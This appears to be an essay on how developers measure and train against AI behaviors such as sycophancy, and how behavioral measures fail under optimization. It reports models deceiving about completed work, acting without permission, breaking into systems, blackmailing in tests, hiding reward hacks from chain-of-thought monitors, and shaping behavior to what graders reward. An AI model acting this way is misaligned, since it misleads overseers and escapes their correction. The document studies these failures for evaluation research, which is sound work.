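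Researchers still needed scores to check the remedy, and the standard tests missed part of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could pass these tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, which is closer to what Anthropic probably does, reduced this misbehavior but did not eliminate it. Anthropic lists other limits, including that longer training sometimes weakened inoculation's effect.

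Inoculation prompting has performed fairly well against alternatives. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defense against emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried teaching the distinction earlier in training, which did worse than inoculation prompting on tests similar to the harmful training data and about equally well on less similar ones.

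### The release OpenAI called off

After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to hold back releases based on testers' judgment, even when a problem was hard to quantify. It has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved. It confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release the model.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, gives two reasons for the decision. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, as The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can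 evade human oversight* also reports.

Bad test scores and researchers' concerns probably both favored the delay, so it is unclear whether the promise made a difference. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by researchers, which sounds like judgment. But Mint reports that the model did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want of it. OpenAI already had a suitable test. When it released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, it published new alignment evaluations that covered staying within authorized limits. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that behavioral tests can now block a release at OpenAI, but there is still no public case of testers' impressions blocking one when the scores were good, as they were in April 2025.

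The company was also under heavy outside pressure. Over the summer its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and accessed government websites without permission. Any of these things could have been the deciding factor.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deception, then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior in later models built on the same base.

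### When a description is enough to grade with

This suggests a more serious objection to the packaging claim. Academics used to have to build a benchmark because computers couldn't apply an instruction such as "don't flatter the user", but language models can. If a model can grade answers against a written description, almost any clearly described finding could become a reward without anyone publishing a benchmark.

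A developer could train against the framing effects that developers appear to have ignored by writing one sentence: "Advice should not depend on whether a probability is stated as a chance of success or of failure." One model would write pairs of prompts, and the model in training would answer them. A grader would read both answers along with the sentence and reward the pair if the advice matched. The developer would need to have read about the finding, but would not need the researchers' prompts or scoring code.

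OpenAI already grades in nearly this way. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, gave a GPT-5 grader the entire Model Spec, a conversation, and a short rubric defining compliance for that case. The grader rated each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. On 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for the GPT-5 reasoning model.

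Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should in theory be enough without rubrics, but that rubrics made the grading more accurate for a small amount of human work. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt. People also labeled invented answers as compliant or not, to check whether the grader's judgments matched theirs. The grading relied mostly on the Spec, but people still had to decide what it meant in particular cases.

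### What Petri and Bloom leave for people to do

Anthropic has released tools that automate much of the rest. It built them because tests take a long time to develop and can become obsolete when their questions leak into training data or models become too capable for them.

Petri, released in October 2025, is a tool for exploring model behavior. An auditor model plays out scenarios with the model under study, and a judge model scores the transcripts for problems such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that others would see its results as neutral.

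Bloom is for measuring one behavior. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how it turns a description into a score:

1. A model reads the description, and any example transcripts, and works out what the researcher wants to measure.
2. It invents scenarios likely to bring out the behavior.
3. It plays the user, and any tools, in a conversation with the model under study.
4. A judge rates how strongly the behavior appeared, from 1 to 10. The headline figure is the share of conversations rated 7 or more.

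Bloom produced benchmarks for four behaviors, including sycophancy toward delusional users, and tested 16 models on them. Conceiving, refining and generating the benchmarks took a few days. The best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, but the comparison covered just 40 transcripts. Bloom also distinguished ordinary models from versions with a planted quirk in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, the quirk was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

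Each of the four benchmarks used 300 conversations per model. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 5% with 80% power, but not from one of 9%. A developer can generate more conversations, so statistical power is limited mostly by computing costs.

The score still depends on choices the description leaves open, such as which model plays the user. One planted quirk stood out by about six points on the ten-point scale with most models in that role, but by only one point with GPT-5. When asked to invent political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 leaned toward one side. Someone has to notice such differences by reading the samples, which Gupta and colleagues call the most hands-on part of the work. A model now does most of the operationalization, but a person still has to check whether it measured the right thing.

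The packaging claim therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Turning a description into a reward still requires prompts, a grader and a decision about what counts as good. By the definition used here, that is close to an evaluation, whoever builds it. But if a few days' work can produce one, the lack of a benchmark can't be what keeps a large company from training against a behavior it cares about. The remaining obstacles are deciding what the model should do instead, which is hard in the case of anchoring, and finding a reason to do the work.

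Academics may still gain from packaging their findings, since a ready-made test saves even those few days. Anthropic made a similar case for concrete examples when it presented a set of simulated failures, such as an agent altering records. It argued that developers can measure similar failures once someone has pointed one out.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Findings with scores seem to become training targets more often than findings without them. At least three other factors could produce this pattern even if the scores had no influence.

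Companies may build tests for what they have already decided to fix. OpenAI's history fits this well, since it decided to act on sycophancy and emotional reliance before it had finished its release tests for either, and it had the Model Spec before it had the full set of evaluations for it. The blackmail scenarios fit less well, because Anthropic found the behavior during an assessment and only then concluded that its safety training needed work. If a company publishes the dates, they can show whether the decision or the test came first for a particular behavior.

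**Severe behavior prompts both the evaluation and the fix.** A model that blackmails people or encourages a delusion alarms people, so researchers measure the behavior and developers train against it. Anchoring doesn't cause the same alarm. This difference explains the neglect of most cognitive biases, however the findings were packaged. Severity also fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults resembled those behind a summer of security incidents. It doesn't explain hallucination well, because hallucination was serious and widely measured but slow to improve. Relationship advice is an intermediate case, because Anthropic needed a measurement to see how large the problem was. Severity probably explains more than packaging does when the harm is obvious, and less when the harm can be seen only by counting cases.

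**Companies disclose mainly the changes they can show with numbers.** A system card has an obvious place to report an improved score, but no place to report that an employee read a psychology paper and rewrote some example answers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. It admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Had that update gone well, outsiders might never have learned that it included a new reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec is not a full account of its training.

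Selective disclosure is the hardest of the three to test, because companies don't publish the cases that would reveal it. It would make scores look more important than they are. We would learn more about it from interviews with the people who choose training data, like those *The New York Times* conducted with OpenAI employees about ChatGPT's effects on users, than from more system cards.

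## What happens to a behavioral measure once models are trained on it

When a developer trains a model on a behavioral score, the score will almost certainly improve, but the behavior may improve less or even get worse. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is now called Goodhart's law, and people usually take it to mean that a measure stops reflecting what it measured once someone optimizes for it.

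In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize their scheme. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another.

### Picking the luckiest version

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model and scores each for candor, the willingness to tell users unwelcome truths. Each score is the version's true candor plus an error, such as luck in which prompts the test included:

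score = trait + error

Suppose we score 100 models for candor, and each score is the sum of the model's true candor and a random error. If candor and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.5 units above average. Because candor and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, each accounts on average for half of that lead, and the top-scoring model's true candor is only about 1.8 units above average.

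The developer's improvement is real, but only half as large as it looks. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a test is can discount the result. If the error came from the choice of prompts, retesting the winner on new prompts also works, and the new score will average about 1.8. But if the error came from a consistent grader bias, such as one toward blunt openings, the same grader will overrate that version again.

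Several tests are better than one if their errors are independent. Selecting on the average of four such tests would raise the gain in candor to about 2.2 units. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) makes a similar case for combining ability benchmarks, but warns that what many scores share may not be the intended trait. Existing statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark results often measured model size instead. Similarly, four sycophancy tests that use the same grader would share its biases.

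These figures also assume that huge errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal are extremely far apart. If large discrepancies are common enough, raising the score can fail to advance the goal or even harm it. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of triggering a grader bug that adds ten points. Among 100 versions, the chance that at least one triggers it is 63%, and a version that does will almost always score highest, whatever its candor. The expected gain in candor falls from 1.8 units to about 0.8.

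### When the link itself breaks

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a model outside the range in which the measure and the behavior were correlated. Among ordinary chatbots, those that use more cautious phrases may well be better calibrated. But a developer who rewarded such phrases heavily enough could produce a model that hedges even about settled facts, such as the boiling point of water. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sudden.

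Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and training against that reward model produces longer answers that are no better. Something similar could happen with relationship advice. An adviser who has weighed both sides of a quarrel will usually mention the absent partner's view. If a developer rewards mentioning that view, the model may learn to add "your partner may see this differently" and still take the user's side.

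In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, such as a company or the model itself. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted rankings on Chatbot Arena. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, accuses Google of comparing its new model with whichever earlier Gemini made it look better, most clearly on sycophancy. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it studied as too weak to game the measure themselves, but called it entirely plausible that later ones would.

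### Why behavioral constructs are exposed

A behavioral test samples only a small part of the behavior it is meant to measure. Sycophancy, for example, includes praising bad poems, abandoning correct answers and accepting a one-sided story about a partner. Training a model to avoid one of these may not change the others. GPT-5 seems to fit this pattern on the ELEPHANT benchmark, where it validated users much less than GPT-4o did but accepted their assumptions slightly more often.

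Graders also judge behavior mostly by wording, which a model can change without changing much else. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a model may write "I may be wrong" while remaining poorly calibrated, or describe empathy while giving replies that make users dependent on it. Psychologists know these problems from testing people, who can get coaching, see the questions in advance, or give the answers that make them look good. A model in training gets far more practice than any human test taker. *Machine Psychometrics* is an argument rather than an experiment, but researchers can easily check its calibration example by comparing how sure a model sounds with how often it is right.

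Many benchmarks had weak evidence of construct validity even before anyone trained on them. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Defines it in a way that is widely agreed | about 41% |
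| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Selects at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% used one that is open to dispute. Alignment benchmarks, which measure properties such as "harmlessness", often did this. These counts are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

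The review may understate the problem for behavioral tests, because most of the benchmarks compare at least some answers with a fixed correct one, and only 17.1% use a language model as a judge. Evidence of validity also describes the models researchers tested at the time, so if a developer later trains on the benchmark, someone has to check whether the score still tracks the behavior.

### Training too hard against flattery

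Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever it abandons a correct answer because the user objected. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is never to change an answer. An over-corrected model would keep defending its mistakes, or withhold deserved praise.

A test can detect this only if the user is sometimes right. In this example, with invented figures, half of the users who object are right.

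| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way when the user is wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Gives way when the user is right | 90% | 60% |
| Makes the right choice overall | 75% | 75% |

A sycophancy test that contained only mistaken users would show a 75% improvement, although the model makes the right choice exactly as often as before. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want researchers to apply signal detection theory to AI systems. Psychologists use it to separate the ability to tell two cases apart from a general readiness to answer one way. Its basic measure is:

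d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model gives way when it should, and F is how often it gives way when it shouldn't. d′ is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is 1.53 both before training (1.28 − (−0.25)) and after it (0.25 − (−1.28)), so the trained model gives way less often but is no better at distinguishing good objections from bad ones.

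Real models show some signs of over-correction. Two Claude models that flattered users less also became more of a "wet blanket". An instruction to be less validating or indirect made GPT-4o challenge users' assumptions far more often than people do. Neither result measures how often a model rejects a correction it should accept, and the wet-blanket replies may have another cause.

### Google's accidental penalty

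The clearest evidence of a measure failing under training comes from the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model.

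According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training. Anyone who tracked only those terms would have thought the penalty was working. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

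This is an example of causal Goodhart. The model mentioned shortcuts because it was taking them, so discouraging the mentions didn't stop the shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can produce that without such a penalty. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments in which models learned exploits that carried over to new tasks and became more frequent as the models became more capable.

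Grading the reasoning doesn't always do this much damage. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally shown models' reasoning to some of its graders, and concluded that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Google's penalty may have done more damage because it targeted shortcuts directly, so the model gained more by not mentioning them.

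### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model could also score well on many behavioral tests because it has learned to work out what graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

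The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or suspected a test.

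Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand results for honesty are as worrying as the 87%. When the later version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did, so a developer whose honesty test made its purpose obvious would have judged the later version more honest.

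The researchers found the same trend in coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions increasingly chose the style the grader preferred. When the documents instead put users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in conflict, the results changed comparatively little during training. Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency to side with the grader. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to reward hack.

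The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave. The documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. But the method addresses a problem that more test questions can't solve, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will do well on those too.

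### Defenses and their limits

Developers can train with one grader and test with another. In the example of the 100 versions, a second grader with independent errors would score the winner about 1.8 units above average, which is its true lead. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance suggests that using a different grader can make a large difference, since clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the company's automated test measured.

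However, graders from the same family may not be independent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The grader missed 19% of them when it saw only GPT-6 Astra's actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The reason is unknown, but the institute warns that related models may have similar blind spots. Changing the grader also does little about a model that has learned to score well with graders in general.

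Hidden test items prevent memorization. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index with many secret tasks, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Secrecy may explain only part of the fall, because the new tasks are also deliberately ambiguous. The index also mostly measures abilities rather than behavior.

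Keeping a benchmark private may not help in every case. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of them but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden items rewarded. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on real markets.

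Whenever a company uses its own hidden test to choose between versions of a model, it also selects for that test's errors, even if no version has trained on the questions. Writing new items regularly reduces this problem, and tools such as Anthropic's Bloom make that easier, but scores on different items are harder to compare over time.

Measuring behavior in real use avoids some of these problems, partly because models are less likely to identify the situation as a test. According to Exame, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they might be under evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5's sycophancy fell at least as much in live conversations as on the fixed test, which suggests that the test score remained a fairly good measure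 of sycophancy after OpenAI trained on it.

Real use can also reveal failures that benchmarks miss. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported before launch that, according to people with direct access to the project, Gemini 4 did worse in actual work than on benchmarks. Google disputed that it was underperforming. But live measurement finds a problem only after users have encountered it, and detecting rare behaviors requires enormous samples. User ratings are no substitute, as OpenAI learned when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings.

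Some stress tests continue real conversations, such as the one Anthropic used on relationship advice. The developer can repeat such a test before release, and the prompts are realistic because users wrote them. But the conversations show where older models failed, so a new model with different faults could pass. They also come only from people who chose to share them.

The strictest way to protect a measure is to keep it out of training altogether. Google says it avoids training its models directly against their monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a researcher describes a similar precaution, in which reinforcement learning rewards only the model's actions, never its reasoning, and the test environments are separate from the training ones.

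Companies sometimes accidentally train on signals they meant to keep out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Training can also change a measure that the grader has no access to. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalized a model only for what it wrote outside its reasoning. In one setting, the model could open a file that checked its answers and read the solution there. Its reasoning mentioned the file early in training, but later the model worked through the problem without mentioning it. A developer who had kept the reasoning from the grader could still have lost a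 useful warning.

### Is a bad measure better than none?

Despite these failures, developers still have reason to measure behavior, because an unmeasured behavior may drift further than a badly measured one. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 versions, the expected gain in the trait is about 2.5 × √r units, where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. With r at 0.5, the gain is the 1.8 units given above. Even when 90% of the variation is noise (r = 0.1), the gain is about 0.8 units.

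Without a measure of candor, the developer would choose between versions by something else, such as user approval. If candor has a correlation of −0.5 with approval, picking the most popular of 100 versions lowers candor by about 1.25 standard deviations. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong in roughly this way.

An unmeasured trait can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

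This is a strong argument for measuring behavior, but a weaker one for training on every measure. A noisy sycophancy score is probably still worth training on, because people can read the replies and see whether the flattery has stopped. Google's penalty was worse for monitoring than no penalty, because it taught the model to leave out the evidence a monitor would look for. When a measure depends on a model revealing its own misconduct, developers have good reason to track it without training on it.

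Some academic tests may be valuable because companies have ignored them. Tests for framing effects, for example, probably still work about as well as when researchers wrote them. Researchers who want a company to train on their benchmark could release part of it for that purpose and keep the rest, with a different grader, to check whether the behavior really changed.
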